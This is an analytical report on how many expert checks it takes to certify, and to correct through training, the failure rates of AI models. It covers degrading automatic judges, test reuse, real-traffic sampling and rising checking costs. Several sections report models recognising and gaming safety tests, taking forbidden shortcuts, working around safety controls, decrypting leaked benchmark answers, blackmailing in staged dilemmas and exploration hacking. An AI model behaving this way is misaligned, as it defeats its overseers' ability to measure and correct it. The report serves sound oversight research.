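A fixed automatic check can get worse as the model it checks gets better. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined programs that 17 models had written for HumanEval, a set of coding problems. It used HumanEval's original tests as the checker and an extended set of tests to identify the wrong programs. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is probably because Vicuna-7B's wrong programs failed on ordinary inputs, while GPT-4o's failed only on unusual ones.

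A drop in the checker's detection rate makes the better model look more reliable than it is. If the rate falls from 98.5% to 69% and the model fails as often as before, the checker will report 30% fewer failures.

Checkers that give a score are easier to repair than pass-or-fail tests because their pass mark can be reset for a new model, though this takes labelled answers from that model. Iyengar compared wrong maths answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 scoring models let through more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. Once Iyengar reset the pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of 19 did, about what chance would produce.

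AI judges trained specially for the job also become less accurate when they judge newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three models and three training methods to train nine judges to pick the right one of two answers to a maths problem. The training answers came from older, weaker models. All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models.

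Judges trained on the newer models' answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on the same test, so out-of-date training caused at least part of that loss. Some of it could also arise because strong models' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. Unfamiliar questions reduced accuracy more. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were 2.1 to 10.2 points less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training.

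These judges were small, and larger ones may drift less. But a slight drift can ruin an estimate of rare failures, so the company needs fresh expert labels for every new model, even if it keeps the same judge. The failures it plants to test its human experts should come from the new model too.

### When the test set wears out

Suppose experts write an answer key for 3,000 questions, so that software can grade any model on them without further expert work. A model gets 12 wrong, and the developers adjust it until it gets none wrong. The rule of three no longer applies, because the developers chose this version based on its answers to these same questions. A model that had memorised the key would also get none wrong, and it might fail on all other questions.

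Reusing a test can make its results unreliable even if developers never train on it. If they try 20 versions that each fail on 0.1% of questions, the chance that at least one passes without an error could be as high as 64%. Bonferroni's correction fixes this if the developers learn only that a version failed and stop at the first one that passes. The 20 versions could then have been listed in advance, so 5,989 questions are enough for all of them. The correction fails if the developers see which questions went wrong, because they can tailor the next version to those questions.

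*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) deals with the general case, in which an analyst chooses each query after seeing the results of earlier ones. If every query uses a fresh batch of examples, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of queries. The paper gives a method for which that number grows only with the square root of the number of queries, so a hundred times as many queries take ten times as many examples. It also reports a proof by other researchers that no computationally efficient method can do much better. Equivalently, *The Generic Holdout* (2018) says that the number of queries a dataset can answer correctly grows with the square of its size.

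*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a practical way to limit what developers learn from a test set. Developers work freely with one set of examples, while software controls access to a second, the test set. When they ask about a new version, the software compares its results on the two sets. If the results are close, the developers learn only that. If they differ a lot, the software releases the test result with some random noise added. The method estimates averages to within a margin, so it doesn't replace the clean checks behind a 0.1% bound.

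For open-ended answers like the company's, reusing requests saves almost no money, because experts have to read each new version's answers anyway and fresh requests cost very little by comparison. With one release a month, 3,000 fresh checks each time would cost $1.8 million a year, so the company should reserve them for versions it seriously intends to release.

A published test can also become less reliable without anyone reusing it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, have leaked onto the web through papers and blog posts. In some cases, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

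### When the model recognises the test

Suppose a model fails on 1% of the requests it classifies as real and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of test requests, it will treat only about 30 of the company's 3,000 test requests as real, and the experts will have a 74% chance of finding no failures. If they find none, the company would report an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate of a model that fails about ten times as often in use.

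In 2025, laboratories measured test recognition mainly by reading what models wrote while reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to a third of scheming runs. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. It then withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three staged scenarios, including one about blackmail. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations, according to its explanation quoted in Willison (2025).

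Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often a model makes such remarks in tests and in real traffic, notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, where each had chances to sabotage safety research. People reviewed a subset of the cases that an AI grader had flagged and found no real sabotage. The study also measured how often models brought up the possibility of being in a test, and whether they could detect a test when asked. Sonnet 4.5 said unprompted that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without a reasoning stage and 36.3% with one. For a preview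 of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

Souly and colleagues also showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to be a test. When the simulation used ordinary coding tasks, the best model distinguished simulated sessions from the institute's real ones only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to identify because models used the high stakes as a clue. Better simulation can't fully remove that clue, and people most need assurance in high-stakes situations. Souly and colleagues point out that the test would still be representative if models were equally likely to judge real high-stakes tasks to be tests.

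Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. In each of three commercial families, the newest model did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within months.

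A model's recognition that it is being tested biases the measured failure rate only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the bias can go in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models behaved less safely in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved or worsened the results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

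*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark. With that line, the new model, Claude Fable 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without it. The rate for Fable 5.1 changed little, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

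Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, released alongside Fable 5.2, examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, recognising the test appeared to influence something the model chose to do, compared with 32–36% for earlier models (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how those choices changed. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the audit's failure rates are too low or too high.

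### Sampling from real use

The most direct remedy is to test the new model on requests real users have already sent. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted the failures. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

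This largely removed the signs of a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the disallowed-content categories that OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts also cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which the method predicted would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, when the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute this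 error to differences between their test set-up and the live service. The same grader marked answers before and after release, so both the predicted and real rates would omit any failures it habitually misses.

The company could do this with people instead of a grader. If its experts read the new model's answers to 3,000 of last week's requests and find no failures, the 0.1% bound is valid for last week's mix.

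But last week's requests can't include what users will try once they have access to the new model, such as using its new features or searching for its weaknesses. Williams and colleagues also had to exclude business accounts and conversations with attached files because of privacy rules and technical limits. If a model acts through tools, somebody has to simulate them, because an untested model could do real damage with live ones. Like any random sample, past requests are also unlikely to catch very rare failures.

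Developers can observe some real use before release by having their own staff use the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That rate depends on what the monitoring can detect, and an AI company's staff ask for different things than the public does.

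A staged release brings the checked sample closer to deployed use. If the company first gives the new model to a random 1% of its users, it gets about 10,000 real requests a day and can draw its 3,000 checks from those. A model that fails 1% of the time would give about 100 bad answers a day during the trial, instead of the 10,000 it would give in a full release.

The company has to keep sampling after the full release, because the requests will keep changing. A hundred random checks a day would cost $5,000 and take 50 hours of expert time. If the failure rate suddenly jumped to 1%, the experts would have a 95% chance of finding a failure within three days. By then, users would have received about 30,000 bad answers.

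## How many human labels does oversight during training need?

So far, the company has used the experts' labels to measure a fixed model. It can also train the model on those labels, so that each failure the experts find makes similar failures less likely. It then needs to know how much harm the model will do before training corrects it, rather than a bound on the failure rate of one version.

### When no single decision matters much

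In 2021 Paul Christiano described the favourable case, a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do much damage and so only average behaviour over a long period matters. The company can then label a random fraction of the model's real decisions, retrain on them and repeat. When users start asking for different things, the model may do badly for a while, but the new requests soon turn up in the labelled sample and the model adapts. The only harm from the change comes from the failures before then.

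Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate Christiano's condition as a formula. Let *D* be the most that any one decision can cost, *L* the delay before retraining takes account of it, and *T* the number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with a model that always behaves as intended can grow no faster than

*D* × *L* × √*T*

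The average loss per decision therefore shrinks as 1/√*T*. Suppose a bad answer costs at most $10 and the company retrains every night. If we treat each day's million answers as one decision, *D* is $10 million. Ignoring the formula's unknown constant, the loss after a year is at most $10 million × √365, or $191 million. That is 5% of the $3.65 billion a year of only bad answers would cost, and after four years the share falls to 2.6%. Mathematicians have proved such bounds for convex problems, where training can't get stuck at a poor solution. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly but has no proof.

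The formula also assumes feedback on every decision. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, cover the case where people label only some of them. Suppose a learner that gets a label for each of *T* decisions makes at most *R*(*T*) avoidable mistakes, meaning mistakes beyond those of the best policy it could have learned. If people label about *m* of the decisions, chosen at random, the limit becomes

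(*T*/*m*) × *R*(*m*)

Dividing by *T* gives *R*(*m*)/*m* avoidable mistakes per decision. This rate depends on the number of labels, not the share of decisions they cover, so a busier service needs no more labels to reach the same average quality, as with random checks of a fixed model. *R*(*m*) typically grows like √*m*, so halving the rate takes four times as many labels. If some policy the learner could choose agrees with the human on every decision, *R*(*m*) grows only like the logarithm of *m*, and halving the rate takes a little more than twice as many labels. For a simpler prediction problem, *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2004) proved matching upper and lower limits on the excess error for a fixed number of labels, so no method could do much better on that problem.

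### Choosing what to label after the decision

The labelled decisions have to resemble the unlabelled ones. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a way to ensure this. The model makes its decision, and then a random draw determines whether a person will label it. Because the model can't predict the draw, the decisions it learns from can't differ noticeably from the rest. This also removes the problem of models recognising tests, since any real request may turn out to be a test.

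Arbital calls the full procedure overkill for most systems and says researchers will probably never need a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose the cases. It describes the procedure to show that a nearly watertight solution exists and is fairly cheap. If the company labelled 0.1% of its answers this way, it would need 1,000 labels a day, at a cost of $50,000 and 500 expert-hours.

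The guarantee has gaps, though. A failure that happens once in a million decisions would appear among the labels about once every 1,000 days, so training would almost never correct it. Labels also can't correct behaviour the model hasn't yet shown. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward, so that training can't reinforce them.

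Mistaken labels also do more harm in training than in certification. If experts miss 30% of failures during certification, the company can loosen its bound from 0.1% to 0.14% to allow for that. In training, each bad answer marked as good teaches the model to give more answers like it. If all the experts overlook the same drug interaction, retraining may remove every other kind of failure and make that one more common. Buhl and colleagues therefore list reliable human judgement among their key assumptions and hope to support it with debate between AI systems, which a later section covers.

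### How many failures happen first

Suppose experts review a random 0.1% of decisions and catch 70% of the failures they see. Each failure then has a 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007 chance of being caught. On average, about 1,430 failures (1/0.0007) will happen before the experts catch the first. There is a 5% chance that more than 4,280 will.

This number doesn't depend on how often the model fails. The failure rate determines only how long the failures take to accumulate:

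| Failure rate | Failures a day | Average time until experts catch one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 3.4 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.4 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 143 days |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 3.9 years |

One example may not be enough to correct the model. If retraining needs 20 examples, about 28,600 failures will happen before the company finds them, and more will happen while it retrains.

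The company can accept that if the failure is a missing source, but not if it is an overdose that could kill a child. To bring the average down to ten failures, it would have to review 14% of its answers, which would cost $7.1 million a day. Even reviewing every answer wouldn't prevent the first death if users had already received the answer, so when harm is irreversible, the check has to come before the action.

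Developers can also design the setting so that mistakes do less damage. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. For a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, it works in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends back a report, and the developers reset the data centre. This limits what any one decision can do and how far bad decisions can build on one another. But Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case for safety this way.

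### Asking before acting

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study agents for which one mistake can be irreparable. An agent faces *T* situations in turn. In each, it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, such as a doctor supervising an AI doctor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through all *T* situations safely. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor. The goal is for its chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's while the share of situations in which it asks for help falls towards zero.

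They first prove that this is impossible in general. The possible situations can divide into many sections, where the right action in one gives no clue about the next. If the agent asks about a shrinking share of situations, it will never ask about most sections and will have to guess in them. Each wrong guess may carry only a small risk, but over enough situations the risks accumulate until catastrophe is almost certain, even if the mentor would have avoided it every time.

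The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless. The proof also assumes local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor approved in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent follows a weighted mix of candidate policies and keeps its mistakes few by shifting weight away from those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help at random now and then. It also asks whenever it has no similar case to rely on, which keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

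If *n* numbers describe each situation, the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues lowers the exponent to (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), and extends the result to agents that must also achieve goals in a world where some actions can't be undone. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these are the shares of a year's 365 million decisions on which the company's model would have to ask:

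| Numbers describing each situation | 2024 result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 63% | 41% |
| 100 | 95% | 91% |

If each input takes ten numbers to describe, the newer result allows about 149 million questions a year, which would cost $7.4 billion at $50 each. Halving the share of decisions that prompt a question would take about four million times as many decisions. A request to a language model probably needs far more than ten numbers. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real system might ask much less often, but the theorems don't show that it would.

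Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 bounds are "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large. They suggest that starting from an existing set of examples could significantly reduce the number of questions. The guarantee also requires the agent to judge perfectly how similar two situations are, and reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs remains an open problem. The guarantee only measures the agent against its mentor, so the agent will share the mentor's blind spots.

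### A few good labels or many weak ones

For low-stakes training, the company also has to decide how accurate its labels should be. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) divided a fixed budget between accurate labels and cheap, error-prone ("weak") ones. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3 8B, a small language model, on yes-or-no versions of standard science, reading and common-sense questions. Accurate labels gave the true answer and cost a notional $1 each, while weak labels came from a much smaller model and cost $0.10 each. They trained Llama on the weak labels first and then on the accurate ones.

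They found three regimes:

- With $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels, because even those were too few to finish training.
- With $256 to $512, a mixture was best. The model could learn most of what the weak labels had to teach, but the budget couldn't buy enough good labels to replace them.
- With $1,024 or more, it was best to buy only good labels.

These thresholds come from five datasets. Averages over three datasets show how accuracy rose with the budget:

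| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Because weak labels were cheap, they took up about half of the $257 budget and only 4% of the $1,025 budget. If the company paid $50 for a good label and $5 for a weak one, the same thresholds would be $3,200, $12,800 to $25,600, and $51,200. Putting two examples in each prompt also raised accuracy, from 70% to 75% at the $65 budget.

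Larger models seemed to need fewer labels. On MMLU, 256 or 1,024 good labels didn't reliably draw out the knowledge stored in Llama-3 8B, but they drew out most of it in the 70B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, since OpenAI's training service differed from their own set-up and GPT-4o-mini's earlier training may have made the test especially easy.

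This early result comes from models that are now small and old. The tasks had yes-or-no answers, and the experiments didn't test how to reach accuracy above 99%. The company wants a failure rate below 0.1%. At that level, good labels might matter more because they settle difficult cases, or less because the model may already do the task well.

Later work also favours quality, although it often changes several things at once. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) describes a Google method in which a language model labels a large pool of examples. Software then finds confusing cases, where the two labels overlap. Experts label only those, the model retrains, and the cycle repeats. With 250 to 450 expert labels, a model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts 55–65% better than one trained on about 100,000 crowdworker labels. That is 220 to 400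 times fewer labels, well short of the "up to" 10,000 in the headline. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of expert labels from that of choosing informative cases.

Human labels can also improve weak labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trains reward models, which score answers so that training can favour the better ones. To compare two answers, it gives several AI models similar pairs that people have labelled, then combines the models' judgements. After each round, the developers check the result against a separate set of human labels.

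Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that the quality of AI-written training data had a large effect on how often Claude took unethical shortcuts, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined similar shortcuts lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A dataset in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas matched the best result of this approach with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. These results suggest that a person's time may be better spent improving examples than adding more of the same, though they don't show how many human labels a developer needs.

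A good label may also cost more than the expert's time. When labellers have an AI assistant, they can save effort by copying its answers. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes planting tasks on which the assistant's answer is deliberately wrong, and paying a bonus to labellers who get them right. If one task in 20 is planted, the company must pay for about 1,053 checks to get 1,000 new labels, plus the bonuses and the cost of preparing the planted tasks.

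### Keeping some labels out of training

Labels that the company trains on can certify the model that came before that training, but they can't certify the resulting model, just as a reused test set can't. Under counterfactual oversight, each label grades a decision that the model made before the company trained on that label, so it is a fair test of that version. If the experts caught every failure, three days of clean labels would support a 0.1% bound on the average failure rate of the versions in use on those days. As with any other update, the bound doesn't carry over to the version that the company trains on those labels.

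A post on the Alignment Forum, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, gives an example of how a test becomes less informative when developers train on it. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developers train each model to pass, and a small change is enough to get a misaligned model through, nearly all the models will pass, and a passing model will have only about a 10% chance of being aligned.

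The 50% figure assumes that each method has an independent chance of working. One commenter objects that the methods could easily all work or all fail together. If none works, each model still has a 10% chance of passing, so after 22 attempts there is a 90% chance that at least one misaligned model has passed. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, so developers have to choose which to train on and which to hold back. That seems right, but they still need some measure they haven't trained on.

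Kutasov and colleagues saw this problem in practice. Training Claude on dilemmas like those in their test lowered its misbehaviour rate on that test but not on separate audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

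The company therefore needs separate budgets for training and auditing. For training, it can choose the answers that will teach the model most, including suspicious ones. For auditing, it should draw answers at random and keep the labels from the developers until they have settled on a version. At 1,000 labels a day, it could pause retraining for three days and use all 3,000 labels to audit the current version, which would cost $150,000. Better models may reduce the training budget but not the audit, because showing that a model fails less than 0.1% of the time takes 2,995 checks without a failure, even if the model learned the task from ten examples.

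## Can expert checking keep pace as outputs grow longer and harder?

The 2,995 clean checks behind a 0.1% bound take the company about 1,500 expert-hours, because each answer takes half an hour to check. If its model wrote long reports or whole programs instead, the same experts would get through far fewer in the same time. With *H* expert-hours and *h* hours per check, they can check *H*/*h* outputs. By the rule of three, if all of these are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

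3*h*/*H*

Suppose the company has 10,000 expert-hours a year, at a cost of $1 million. If each check took half an hour, it could check 20,000 outputs and get a bound of 0.015%. If each took 27 hours, it could check only 370, and the bound would be about 0.8%. Reaching 0.1% would then take about 81,000 hours, or a year's work for 40 people.

The best public models can now complete some tasks of that length. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, describes each model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates the human time for each task, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time, as explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report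 horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

At that pace, tasks become ten times as long each year. If checking time grew in proportion, starting from half an hour, the company's position would worsen quickly:

| Years from now | Hours per check | Checks from 10,000 hours | 95% bound if all are clean | Hours needed for a 0.1% bound |
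|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 20,000 | 0.015% | 1,500 |
| 1 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 15,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 200 | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| 3 | 500 | 20 | 14% | 1.5 million |

The bound loosens partly because it counts failures per output, and each output now contains more work. If checking always takes as long as doing the work, 10,000 hours of checking that finds no failures covers 10,000 hours of work, whether that is 20,000 short answers or 370 long tasks. Both support a bound of about three failures per 10,000 hours of work. A bound per hour may be the right measure if the harm from failures should be weighed against the amount of work done. But if one security hole makes a program unusable regardless of its length, the buyer needs a bound per program, which becomes ten times looser each year.

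### Why checking time may grow more slowly

Checking is often quicker than doing the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations that took professionals seven hours on average. An expert took a little over an hour to compare two finished pieces of work. If checking always took a seventh as long as the task, a 27-hour task would take just under four hours to check, and 10,000 hours of checking would give a bound of 0.12% instead of 0.8%.

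A fixed ratio like that only delays the problem. If task length grows tenfold a year, it cancels a sevenfold saving in checking time in about ten months. Lasting relief requires checking to take a shrinking share of the time needed to do the work. For example, if checking time rose with the square root of task length, it would grow about 3.2-fold a year.

The time horizon also doesn't measure the length of a typical request. A parent's question about a dose, for example, is no longer than it was last year. A model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, so nobody who can tolerate only a 0.1% failure rate would rely on it for tasks that long.

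The tasks AI can complete in real workplaces may be lengthening more slowly than the tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. The comparison is rough because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a broader capability index.

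Progress has been fastest on work that software can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on the tasks in METR's update that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a reason to be wary of using AI judges for that kind of work.

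The trend could slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) used a large share of computing budgets. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November shows no slowdown yet.

The growth rate of time horizons seems better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a 10% change either way would put growth at between eight and 13 times a year. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If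 checks took as long as the tasks, such an error would mean the company's 0.8% bound could be anywhere from 0.35% to 1.9%.

### What checks cost in practice

The half-hour check is invented, but several teams have reported how long real checks take. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had business experts grade six leading models' answers to 413 questions about European management decisions. The answers averaged about 7,500 words. Two experts graded each answer against a general rubric and a checklist written for the question, then ranked all six. An expert took about five hours per question, or 50 minutes per answer. That means covering 150 words a minute, which leaves little time to look anything up.

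The grading took more than 4,000 hours and would have cost over $400,000 at the company's rate, but it covered only 413 answers from each model. Even if a model had no failures, that many answers could only put an upper bound of 0.7% on its failure rate. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met the pass mark on 56.9% of questions. Its failure rate on ordinary requests could be quite different, because the question writers had to rewrite each question until an AI model did badly enough on it, which took about 30 attempts on average.

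GDPval was also expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt 220 tasks three times, and three experts compared each attempt with a professional's work. At just over an hour per comparison, the 1,980 comparisons for one model would take about 2,000 hours and cost the company about $200,000. They offer an automated grader partly because of this expense, though they don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

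Research projects take even longer to check. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI asked AI agents to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, and an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. The table shows how many outputs could be checked in 10,000 expert-hours at these speeds, assuming one expert per output and 20 hours per PaperBench attempt.

| Output checked | Time per check | Checks from 10,000 hours | 95% bound if all are clean |
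|---|---|---|---|
| The company's answers | 30 minutes | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| 7,500-word business answers (EuroExec) | 50 minutes | 12,000 | 0.025% |
| Professional work (GDPval) | about 1 hour | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Reproduced research (PaperBench) | about 20 hours | 500 | 0.6% |

These costs are for single opinions, and the experts often disagreed. In GDPval, experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them 66%. The rank correlations between EuroExec's graders ranged from 0.34 to 0.43, which means two experts put a pair of answers in the same order only about 67% to 72% of the time. Experts who strictly apply a written definition of failure might be more consistent than those who judge overall quality, but the company would have to test that.

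Harder work also requires more expensive experts. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a new test with 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Measuring how long people take by having two specialists do every task would require at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. That is more than $300 an hour, three times what the company pays. At $300 an hour, a 27-hour check costs $8,100, so $1 million buys 123 checks, which would give a bound of 2.4% even if all of them were clean.

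Automatic tests are much cheaper than expert checking, but they can miss problems that people object to. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers, the people responsible for a piece of software, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. They rejected them for poor code quality and broken conventions. These problems are less serious than a security hole, so the share of dangerous changes is presumably much lower. But if the company counts rejected code as a failure, it can't rely on the tests alone.

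### Mistakes in experts' answer keys

If experts write an answer key once, software can grade many models with it. But the key has to be more accurate than the models it grades, which is hard to achieve when the questions are difficult. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for the AI models of the time. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research non-profit, examined its text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. FutureHouse noted that the exam's reviewers didn't have to verify an answer's full reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes. The exam's organisers later reported that experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions.

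If an answer key is wrong on 18% of questions, even a perfect model will seem to fail on 18%. On a test of 3,000 questions, the company's experts would have to review about 540 disagreements to confirm that such a model was right. At half an hour each, that would take 270 hours, far less than checking every answer. But reviewing only disagreements would miss any question where the model's answer and the key are wrong in the same way. To certify a failure rate below 0.1%, the company would also need to check a random sample of about 3,000 answers that agreed with the key. Together, the two checks would take longer than checking 3,000 random answers without a key.

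### When output outruns review

The price of expert time hasn't fallen with the price of AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. A $50 expert check costs about 170 times as much as an answer at the first price and 125,000 times as much at the second.

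If the company spent the same amount on AI and got 13 times as many answers, it would need 13 times as many clean checks to support the same limit on failures per day. If each check also took ten times as long, the expert-hours required would rise 130-fold in a year. That is an extreme case, because customers won't ask 13 times as many questions just because the answers are cheaper.

Random sampling also helps little when every output has to be right. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*). OpenAI estimated that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).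 Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Roughly 400 lack such code and need people to read them, and OpenAI warned that these might contain errors. If a mathematician needed a 40-hour week for each, reading them all would take 16,000 hours, or eight years for one person.

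OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the release, but that figure reflects only errors that led to a withdrawal within a day. Nobody had read a random sample, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate.

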